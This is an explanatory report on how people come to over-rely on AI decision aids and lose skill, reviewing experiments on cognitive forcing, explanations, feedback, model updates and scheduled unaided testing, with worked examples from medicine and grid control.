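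Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but these differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still describe a trade-off, because the designs people liked and trusted least were the ones that helped them perform best when the AI was wrong.

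The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing reduced over-reliance from 77 to 57 per cent among people who scored high and from 50 to 37 per cent among those who scored low, though the second drop was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking. Those people also gave the forcing designs lower ratings for trust and preference. But the evidence that forcing widens the gap between the groups is weak, because the two reductions are not very different in size and, with forcing, both groups found the right ingredient much more often when the AI was wrong.

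The experiment did not test participants after the aid was withdrawn. A doctor who enters "pneumonia" before seeing the aid's advice has at least practised making a diagnosis, but these results can't show whether she would make a better one next time.

### Why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were right. The study used three sets of tasks and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations didn't increase that benefit.

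An explanation of this kind can raise accuracy without improving judgement. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor accepts 80 per cent of its advice, good and bad alike. She gets 74 cases right (72 by accepting good advice and 2 by rejecting bad). If explanations lead her to accept 90 per cent, she gets 82 right, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad and now follows 9 of the aid's 10 mistakes instead of 8. Bansal and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, explanations improved performance only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team.

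One reason for this failure is that people don't study every explanation, because checking each one takes effort. Instead, they may form a general impression of the aid and treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Reading explanations also takes attention away from the task. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, asked people to steer a ship on a screen and work out which of six others was following or hunting them. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw an explanation of its choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any part of their performance. The researchers suggest that explanations may help least in difficult tasks, where people have little attention to spare.

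An explanation may also be convincing when the advice is wrong. If the patient has pneumonia and an old calf injury, "sudden breathlessness and a swollen calf suggest a clot" is still a sensible argument. To reject it, the doctor has to find out about the injury, which isn't in the explanation. A link to the patient's record would help only if the doctor opened it and the record included the injury.

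Some explanations do help. Patton and colleagues cite two reviews and a meta-analysis in which giving the machine's reasons usually improved joint performance. Reasons also reduced over-reliance in the first RoboLeader experiment. In a fact-checking experiment with a language model, people followed fewer wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against each claim. For the breathless patient, such an explanation would include the fever and cough as evidence against a clot, giving the doctor a reason to look further.

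### Giving information without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn more if a decision aid leaves out its recommendation, since someone who already has the answer doesn't need to think about the explanation. Participants compared two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate). Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up in three questions with different meals, and participants answered the first without help, the second with some form of help, and the third without help.

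The researchers measured learning as the improvement from the first question to the last, divided by the room for improvement. Someone who rises from 50 to 65 per cent, for example, has gained 15 of a possible 50 points, or 0.3. In each of three experiments, they compared a simulated AI with two kinds of feedback that people received after answering alone:

| What the AI gave | Learning with AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong and why |
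|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after people decided (268) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only (221) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers while they had it. But only an explanation without a recommendation helped people learn measurably more than being told "right" or "wrong" alone. To use the statement about avocados, people had to notice which meal contained one and draw the conclusion themselves. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants had similar results.

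The failure of the decide-first design is surprising, because people who answered alone and then learned whether they were right did well, and they saw the same explanations as the decide-first group. The difference may be that feedback such as "not quite" shows someone that she has made a mistake, whereas a recommendation shows her only that the AI disagrees. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback than to optional advice, or that the decide-first group accepted or rejected the recommendation without thinking about the reasons.

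If this explanation is right, the doctor who entered "pneumonia" would learn more from finding out that a scan showed a clot than from the aid's disagreement. Hospitals could add such results to the aid's display days later, because the doctor might otherwise never hear what happened to the patient.

These results don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, because the AI was always right, though participants didn't know this. Participants also needed very little reasoning to get from the explanation to the answer. Someone who knows that avocados are fatty has only two meals to choose between, but a doctor who reads that a swollen calf can be a sign of a clot must still connect it with the patient's breathlessness and rule out other illnesses. If she fails, the patient may go untreated. Information without a recommendation therefore seems safer in training cases, or where a second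 check follows.

People who enjoyed mental effort learned more from the explanation alone than those who didn't (0.39 against 0.26). Green arrows drew attention to the explanation in the explanation-only design, but pointed to the recommended answer in the other AI designs. This may have contributed to the difference between the designs.

### Explaining why the obvious answer is wrong

An aid can keep its recommendation and still address the diagnosis the doctor was considering. If she suspected pneumonia, a list of reasons for suspecting a clot may leave her wondering why pneumonia doesn't fit. A contrastive explanation would compare the two. Both illnesses can cause a cough and fever, but only a clot would also explain the swollen calf.

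In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people were asked which of seven exercises was best for each of several fictional characters. One character was a 62-year-old woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. Pilates was the better answer for her because it improves both, but many people would choose resistance training.

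To anticipate such mistakes, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the unaided choices of ordinary people. For each character, the system compared its own recommendation with the most likely different choice, feature by feature:

difference = expert's weight for the feature × (fit of the recommended exercise − fit of the common choice)

The difference is positive for features on which the recommendation is better, such as flexibility, and negative for those on which the common choice is better, such as muscle building. GPT-4 then turned the differences into a short text.

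Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with or without the AI, and five more alone. The AI was right in about 71 per cent of cases. The later unaided scores below are adjusted for how well people did at the start:

| | Score with AI | Wrong advice followed | Later unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the common choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
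| Decide first, then contrast with own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Explanations that drew a contrast with the common choice raised later unaided scores by 8 points compared with ordinary explanations, or about two extra right answers for every five people. Aided accuracy and over-reliance hardly changed, so a hospital that tested only those two outcomes would have missed the benefit.

People may learn more when the system compares its recommendation with an alternative they were likely to have in mind. When the system used a random exercise for the comparison, the later score was 41 per cent, 6 points lower than when it used the common choice, but the difference narrowly missed significance. A doctor who was thinking of asthma would probably learn more from an explanation of why the patient doesn't have asthma than from one of why the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

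People who decided first could see a comparison with their actual choice, but they did no better than those who saw a comparison with the common choice. They also felt less competent and less free to choose, perhaps because the AI kept criticising their answers. Deciding first didn't reduce over-reliance here, unlike in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument against a person's own choice is especially persuasive, even when the AI is wrong. When the AI was wrong, the system also compared its recommendation with an even worse exercise, so the comparison didn't help people find the right one.

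The gain over people without AI is less convincing than the gain over ordinary explanations. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20 per cent with the AI, which may have removed some of the weakest learners from the AI groups only. People without AI also learned almost nothing from practice alone, getting about 30 per cent right during the middle phase and 32 per cent afterwards, so they were easy to outperform.

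### Showing people how they use the aid

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested giving people feedback on how they used help, without changing the help itself. In August 2026, 704 adults practised ten fraction problems, most of them with access to a chatbot, and then solved six new problems alone. The chatbot gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem.

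Some participants then also saw a short message describing how they had used the chatbot on that problem, what this meant for their own practice, and what to notice about their understanding on the next problem. A bar showed how much of the work they had done themselves. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback, because it concerns people's thinking about their own thinking. The doctor's message might say that she had asked for the diagnosis before examining the patient's legs, and so had not practised linking the two findings.

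Other participants got points based on how much help they used. A correct answer was worth ten points without AI or with guidance only, five after asking for an intermediate result, and one after asking for the complete answer. A fourth chatbot group got both the feedback and the points.

| | Complete answer requested | Right during practice | Right later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
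| Chatbot only | 18% of problems | 77% | 62% |
| Chatbot and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Chatbot and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Chatbot, feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a later problem by about 51 per cent. Both results are tentative, because Maier and colleagues had planned to test only for improvements, and ordinary two-sided tests would give *p*-values of about 0.05 and 0.06. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They led people to use the chatbot less overall, without making them better at choosing when to use it.

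About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with feedback (38 per cent) as without it (39 per cent). The feedback seems mainly to have made people less likely to keep asking. After asking for one complete answer, people asked for the next one 56 per cent of the time with feedback and 70 per cent without.

The feedback group scored 67 per cent, close to the 65 per cent scored by people who never had the chatbot. There was little reason to expect a much higher score. The feedback encouraged people to do the work themselves, but the group without AI had done all of it and had seen the same correct solutions. The messages contained no teaching about fractions that this group had missed. There was also little harm for the feedback to undo, since people who had the chatbot without feedback scored only 3 points lower than those who never had it, a difference that could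 be due to chance.

It is harder to explain why the feedback helped at all. Over nine practice problems, people with only the chatbot asked for an average of 1.6 complete answers, and people who also got feedback asked for 1.2. That difference, less than half a problem of extra practice, seems too small to raise later scores by 5 points. Reminding people to check their understanding may have helped in other ways, or chance may have exaggerated the effect.

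### Hints and fading help

The chatbot in the fraction experiment gave guidance first, which may be why it did little harm. In Liu and colleagues' similar experiment, most people mainly used the chatbot to get answers. Maier and colleagues suggest that people asked for complete answers less often because they had to request them explicitly. Only a direct comparison of the two chatbots could confirm this, because the studies also differed in participants and problems.

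Hints can fail if people don't try to use them. In older tutoring programs, learners who kept asking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. The doctor could do the same by pressing "hint" until the aid names a clot. A designer could require an attempt between hints, but withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the aid. Withholding answers may also prevent a loss without producing a clear gain, as with the guided mathematics tutor. Bassner and colleagues' 2026 study of programming students, which Maier's team cites, has a similar finding in its title, "less stress, better scores, same learning".

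An aid with fading help gives less help as the user improves. For the first patients with possible clots, it might give the doctor a full explanation. Later it might show only a question about the patient's legs, and eventually nothing until she had entered a diagnosis. By then she would already have the skill, and the aid would be a decide-first design that serves as a safety check, much as AI Consult comments on a clinician's own entries.

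Deciding when to reduce the help is difficult. Suppose the aid stops giving advice in advance once a doctor has correctly diagnosed five suitable patients in a row without help. A doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time would have a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of passing on her first five patients, while one who is right only 60 per cent of the time would have about an 8 per cent chance. Requiring ten in a row would cut the weaker doctor's chance to less than 1 per cent, but it would also cut the stronger doctor's to 35 per cent. For a rare illness, even five patients could take years, so the aid might need practice cases.

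An aid can measure a doctor's skill only from diagnoses she makes before seeing its advice, so an aid that always answers immediately can't detect when she no longer needs it. A fair test of fading, or gradually reducing the aid's help, would compare it with the same amount of help spread evenly over the same period. Otherwise, any benefit might come from giving less help.

These experiments don't show which design leaves people most skilled after weeks or months. The advantage of contrastive explanations could disappear as people forget, or it could grow if people who had to reason for themselves remember more. In the training study that Knowledge at Wharton described, people given help on demand were still behind weeks later, which is a reason to doubt that a help button alone protects skill.

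### Will people use a slower aid?

A common objection to forcing designs is that people will abandon them. A 30-second wait for each of 40 patients adds 20 minutes to a doctor's day, and she will often already have the right diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues expected some users to resist for this reason, but they didn't measure whether anyone stopped using the aid. Participants were still more eager to use the forcing designs often than to work without AI (3.62 versus 3.13 on the five-point scale).

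Short experiments probably understate the problem, because paid participants can't switch to a faster program. Students who could get unrestricted help elsewhere sometimes bypassed the limits on their AI tutor. A busy doctor could likewise type "pneumonia" for every patient just to see the advice, losing time without practising diagnosis.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that stricter designs improve decisions but are less pleasant to use. In the meal experiment, however, forcing improved decisions only when the AI was wrong. It raised the share of right answers by 19 percentage points on those meals and, by the rough calculation above, lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. If these effects were the same with other aids, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the aid was wrong in more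 than about 21 per cent of cases (5/(5 + 19)). With an aid that was wrong in 5 per cent of cases, forcing for every patient would lower accuracy by about 4 points.

This favours using forcing selectively, as the researchers recommend. The aid could have the doctor decide first when its confidence is low and give immediate advice otherwise. That would save time and might catch more of the aid's mistakes, but she would mainly practise on unusual cases. To maintain her skill in ordinary diagnosis, the aid would also have to hold back its advice on some cases where its confidence was high.

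Contrastive explanations avoid much of this conflict. People who saw the common choice alongside the recommendation felt freer to decide than those who saw an ordinary explanation, and didn't find the task more demanding. They also learned more, although how competent they felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

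## How can an organisation keep people and system improving over years?

An organisation that relies on a decision aid for years can protect its results by maintaining the skills its people will need when the aid fails, and by checking each update for new kinds of mistake. Experiments support checking updates, but the advice on maintaining skills rests mostly on expert judgement, because few studies have measured how people perform after years with an aid.

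### Which skills are worth keeping?

Practice takes time, so staff can't keep every skill they once had. Suppose that people with an aid do *g* points better than comparable people who never had it, and that they do *d* points worse than those people whenever the aid is unavailable. If *a* is the share of cases with the aid, it improves results overall when:

*a* × *g* > (1 − *a*) × *d*, which means *a* > *d*/(*g* + *d*)

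If *g* is 4 and *d* is 6, the aid must be available in more than 60 per cent of cases for the average gain to be positive. Most software easily exceeds that. At 99 per cent availability, the average gain is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 6, or 3.9 points per case.

This calculation treats a point lost without the aid as no worse than a point gained with it. In a grid control room, the storm that cuts the aid's data connection may also bring down power lines, so mistakes made without the aid could do far more harm than usual. If each point lost without the aid does *k* times as much harm, the limit becomes *kd*/(*g* + *kd*):

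| Harm of a point lost without the aid (*k*) | Availability needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88.2% |
| 25 | 97.4% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

An aid that works 99 per cent of the time does more harm than good if the mistakes people make when it fails do 100 times as much harm as it prevents when it works.

The gain *g* can also shrink. As people lose skill, they may catch fewer of the aid's mistakes, so a figure measured in the first month may be too high a few years later. The gain also varies between people. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, only the less experienced endoscopists measurably benefited from the aid, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving priority to trainees and early-career doctors. That recommendation considers only *g*, but trainees may also have the largest *d*, because they can fail to learn skills that their seniors already have.

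Organisations have good reason to let some skills fade. Suppose staff could keep *d* at zero by handling 10 per cent of their cases without the aid. Their performance would be 4 points lower on those cases, reducing the overall average by about 0.4 points. If the aid is available 99 per cent of the time, the skill they keep would raise the average by only 0.06 points. Practising on real cases would be worthwhile only if a point lost during a failure did nearly seven times as much harm as a point lost at other times. Simulators avoid that loss, but they still take up working hours.

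An organisation can safely drop a skill if the work can wait until the aid is back, or if a checklist would get people through a failure. A grid engineer whose software fills in switching forms could probably manage with paper instructions if it failed. Diagnosing a fault during a storm can't wait, and no checklist covers every fault. Staff also need enough skill to notice when a working aid is wrong, a benefit the formula doesn't show separately.

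Not everyone has to keep every skill. To always have one person on duty who can diagnose faults from raw alarms, a control centre needs about five such people, since a week has 168 hours. Those five could practise often while their colleagues rely on the aid. One skilled engineer would be enough for a short failure on a quiet day, but might not be in a major storm.

### When a better version makes the team worse

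Operators learn where an aid tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose aid is 95 per cent accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

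This could make the team worse. Suppose the old version makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 patients, all on younger people. The doctor checks those patients carefully and catches 40 of the mistakes, so 10 remain. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but all are on elderly patients, whom she no longer checks. She catches none, so the team's mistakes double from 10 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have learned with a compatibility score:

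compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

An update that introduces no new mistakes scores 1. The paper says the score is 0 if all the mistakes are new, but by this formula it is 0 only if the new version gets wrong everything the old one got right. In the example above, all 20 mistakes are new and the score is still 930/950, or 0.98. A harmful update can therefore score high, because the score gives every case equal weight and doesn't show whether the new mistakes are in cases the doctor has stopped checking.

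The definition of a "locally compatible" update does take this into account. The new version has to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers seldom know in which cases each user trusted the old version, though, so the overall score is easier to use.

To test how updates affect people, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin classified objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct answer from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The correct answers were random, so workers could not learn the task itself, only where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a version that was right 85 per cent of the time.

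Workers earned more after an update that added no new mistakes. When an update did add new mistakes, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. This could drop to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents if all the new version's mistakes occur elsewhere and she doesn't notice.

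Some of the loss was temporary, because workers gradually learned where the new version failed. They saw the result after every object, whereas a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient has returned to hospital. Marvin's mistakes also followed a simple rule about visible features, while a real system's mistakes may follow no rule that a user can see. Relearning is therefore likely to take longer at work than in the game, and frequent updates could prevent staff from ever fully learning one version before the next replaces it.

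Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a new model is compatible with the one it replaces. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000 examples. The new models were better at ranking cases by risk, but they made errors on 24 to 60 per cent of the cases that the old ones had got right. Most real updates probably change less, since few organisations would use a model trained on 200 examples.

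The researchers' remedy is to change what the new model minimises during training:

total penalty = penalty for all mistakes + *λ* × penalty for mistakes on cases the old version got right

With a *λ* of 1, a new mistake counts twice as much as an old one. Raising *λ* improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy up to a point, after which further gains in compatibility required large losses of accuracy. These tests used data sets, so they don't show how much people would have benefited.

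*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the update to each user, because two doctors may trust the same aid on different patients. In one of its tests, the "users" were groups of up to 1,000 records with labels such as "husband" and "unmarried". Tailoring improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 4 per cent for some groups and about 60 per cent for another. Because that test used records instead of people, it too leaves open whether tailored updates help people make better decisions.

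An organisation can check an update without changing how the developer trains it. Before installing the new version, it can run both versions on past cases with known answers and list the cases that only the new version gets wrong. If most of these involve elderly patients, for example, a hospital can warn its doctors or postpone the update. An organisation could test summarising software similarly by running both versions on old control-room logs and counting the important entries that only the new version leaves out.

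Users also need to know how well the aid is performing between updates. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of what goes wrong when people work with AI, argues that people need performance feedback to keep their understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses current. It adds that too many warnings can lead people to ignore the important ones. Emailing users about every small change to a model could have that effect.

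### Learning from operators' corrections

People can improve a system by correcting it. If a grid engineer changes a wrong diagnosis, the developer can add the corrected case to the data for training the next version. Tong describes a more efficient method, active learning, in which the model selects the cases for a person to label, so experts spend their time on the hardest or most ambiguous ones.

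Corrections are much less useful when operators accept nearly everything. Suppose an aid gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and compare two groups of operators:

| | Operators who check carefully | Operators who mostly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's mistakes corrected, of 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Right answers wrongly changed, of 900 | 20 | 5 |
| Final decisions that are right | 940 | 905 |
| Final decisions that match the aid | 920 | 985 |

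An employer who estimated the aid's accuracy from how often operators agreed with it would get 92 per cent with the first group and 98.5 per cent with the second, although the aid is 90 per cent accurate with both. If the first group gradually came to behave like the second, the aid would seem to improve while the team got worse.

Training on the final decisions would also treat uncorrected mistakes as right answers, including 90 of the aid's 100 mistakes in the second group's data. If operators correct a particular kind of mistake less than half the time, most of the relevant examples will contain the mistake, and a model trained on them will probably keep making it. This is especially likely with better aids, because people have less reason to check them.

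Active learning solves only part of the problem. If people label only the cases where the model has low confidence, they won't see the cases where it is wrong with high confidence. The person labelling a case may also accept the model's answer if she sees it first.

The best corrections come from evidence that doesn't depend on the aid, such as a biopsy or an inspection of the transformer. When no such evidence exists, an organisation could have operators judge a random 5 per cent of cases before they see the aid's answer. In 1,000 cases that would give 50 independent judgements, including about five on cases where the aid is wrong, so useful numbers would take months to collect. But the judgements would also show how well people do unaided and give them some practice.

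The organisation shouldn't treat every disagreement in this sample as a correction to the aid. If an operator is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases, the aid is right in 90 per cent and their errors are independent, the aid will be right in 69 per cent of the cases where they disagree. Retraining the aid on the operator's answers could make it less accurate. A second expert or a further test should settle the disagreements before anyone uses them for training.

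### When everyone follows the same advice

An aid can make every member of a group more accurate while making the group as a whole less accurate. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. People who received AI advice became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike, and they contributed less of the knowledge that the AI lacked.

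Suppose five doctors each diagnose 70 per cent of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent. If they vote on each case, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time, because three or more of them are seldom wrong on the same case. Now all five get an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time, and they always follow it. Each doctor improves by 10 points, but they now always agree, so the group is right only 80 per cent of the time. A hospital that measured each doctor separately would miss the group's decline.

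A simulation based on the researchers' experimental data suggests that groups with AI advice can be far less effective than groups without it. Real groups might do better or worse than simulated ones, because colleagues discuss cases and can persuade each other. The loss matters only where an organisation combines several judgements, as when two radiologists read the same mammogram. A patient who sees only one doctor is better off if that doctor is right more often.

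Even so, a single operator needs knowledge of her own to correct the aid. In *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, Pieper (2025) cites Fügener and colleagues and applies the same worry to experts who supply knowledge to an AI. Once they agree on what knowledge suits the system, they may make less use of their individual strengths. For example, if the software has no field for the sound of a transformer, an engineer may stop mentioning it and later stop listening for it.

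Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the AI's advice improved results for both individuals and simulated groups. An organisation could also keep judgements independent by asking each person for an answer before showing anyone the advice. In breast screening, one of the two radiologists could read without the aid. Her readings would lose some of the aid's benefit, but they would provide a second opinion that doesn't depend on it. Reading unaided might also keep her in practice, and the two could swap roles every month.

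### What aviation and endoscopy bodies recommend

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The alert was advisory, but US rules do require airline pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, such as recovering from a stall.

It is hard to tell whether the alert made pilots more skilled. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent practice predicts precise flying, which supports the reasoning behind the alert but doesn't show what effect the alert had. The advice may also fail to address the skills that were weakest in Casner and colleagues' simulator study, because flying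 by hand with the map display on gives no practice in working out the aircraft's position.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published its recommendations in December 2025. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements that experts had approved in an anonymous vote:

| Recommendation | Agreement |
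|---|---|
| Have basic competence in standard endoscopy before using AI | 93% |
| Understand the basic concepts of AI | 90% |
| Develop courses that include practice with approved systems | 99% |
| Know the biases that affect work with AI, such as over-reliance | 93% |
| Train endoscopists not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions | 97% |
| Monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after the introduction of AI | 92% |

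The society describes its position statements as educational, not as rules. The high agreement reflects expert opinion rather than evidence that the recommendations work. Mori and colleagues couldn't grade the evidence in the usual way because there were too few prospective studies, and they report that no study had tested training in how to work with AI. They also found too little evidence to recommend whether trainees should use AI from the start or only after learning the basic skills. Several of the group, including Mori, have received fees from companies that make endoscopy equipment.

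The curriculum's proposed measures against over-reliance include fewer on-screen alarms and fewer false ones, which could conflict with learning. Orzeszko and colleagues suspected that false alarms had helped their trainees learn to look closely. An aid with fewer alarms might suit experienced endoscopists better than beginners, though nobody seems to have compared the two groups.

The monitoring recommendation is the most useful for noticing a loss of skill, but it doesn't include measuring detection with the aid switched off. Mori and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they write that a washout period, a time without the aid, "might also be needed" to see the aid's influence on endoscopists' own ability. They add that clinics may consider removing an aid if monitoring shows unwanted effects.

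The curriculum's case for keeping people involved also has a limit. Mori and colleagues say that the final decision will never rest on AI alone, because it also involves the patient's history and wishes. But they concede that people may debate whether systems that clearly outperform humans at interpreting complex cases will still need human intervention. If such systems arrive, clinics may have less reason to preserve skill at recognising growths, but someone will still have to guide the camera unless a machine takes over that too.

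### Testing people without the aid on a schedule

The Norwegian trial is a useful model for a scheduled withdrawal test, although it was a research project, not routine practice. The endoscopists worked as usual throughout, and a national quality registry already recorded what they found. A clinic with similar records could run such a test mainly by switching off the software.

A clinic would learn little about any one doctor, because reliably detecting a 5-point fall takes more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each period. Ranking individuals by their results would be unfair, then, and might lead doctors to avoid difficult patients. Clinics could pool their results instead. They could also switch the aid off on a few randomly chosen days each month, which would show changes sooner than one long break every few years.

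Switching off a useful aid can harm patients. The ethical difficulty is greatest for less experienced endoscopists, who seem to benefit most from the aid. Testing people on recorded or simulated cases avoids this problem. Radiologists can read old mammograms with known results, and grid engineers can diagnose simulated faults. But an endoscopist who watches recorded videos can show only that she recognises growths, not that she would have steered the camera to them.

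People who know the date of a test may prepare for it. Preparing improves their skill, but their scores will then be higher than they would be if the aid failed suddenly. An organisation could announce that tests will happen without saying when. The tests should also include the thinking that the aid normally does.

To find out whether the aid caused a decline, an organisation also needs to test people who haven't yet had it. Many organisations introduce new software to one team at a time anyway, so they could choose the order at random. Suppose a control centre gives the aid to 20 of its 40 engineers now and to the other 20 a year later. Just before the second group gets it, all 40 diagnose 50 simulated faults without help.

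If engineers typically get about 60 per cent right, chance in the test alone would keep the centre from reliably detecting a difference between the groups of less than about 6 points. Differences in the engineers' ability would raise that threshold, though scores from before the aid arrived would help to correct for them. Several control centres would probably have to combine their results. They could then replace the guess for *d* in the break-even formula with their own measurement and decide how much practice the skill is worth.
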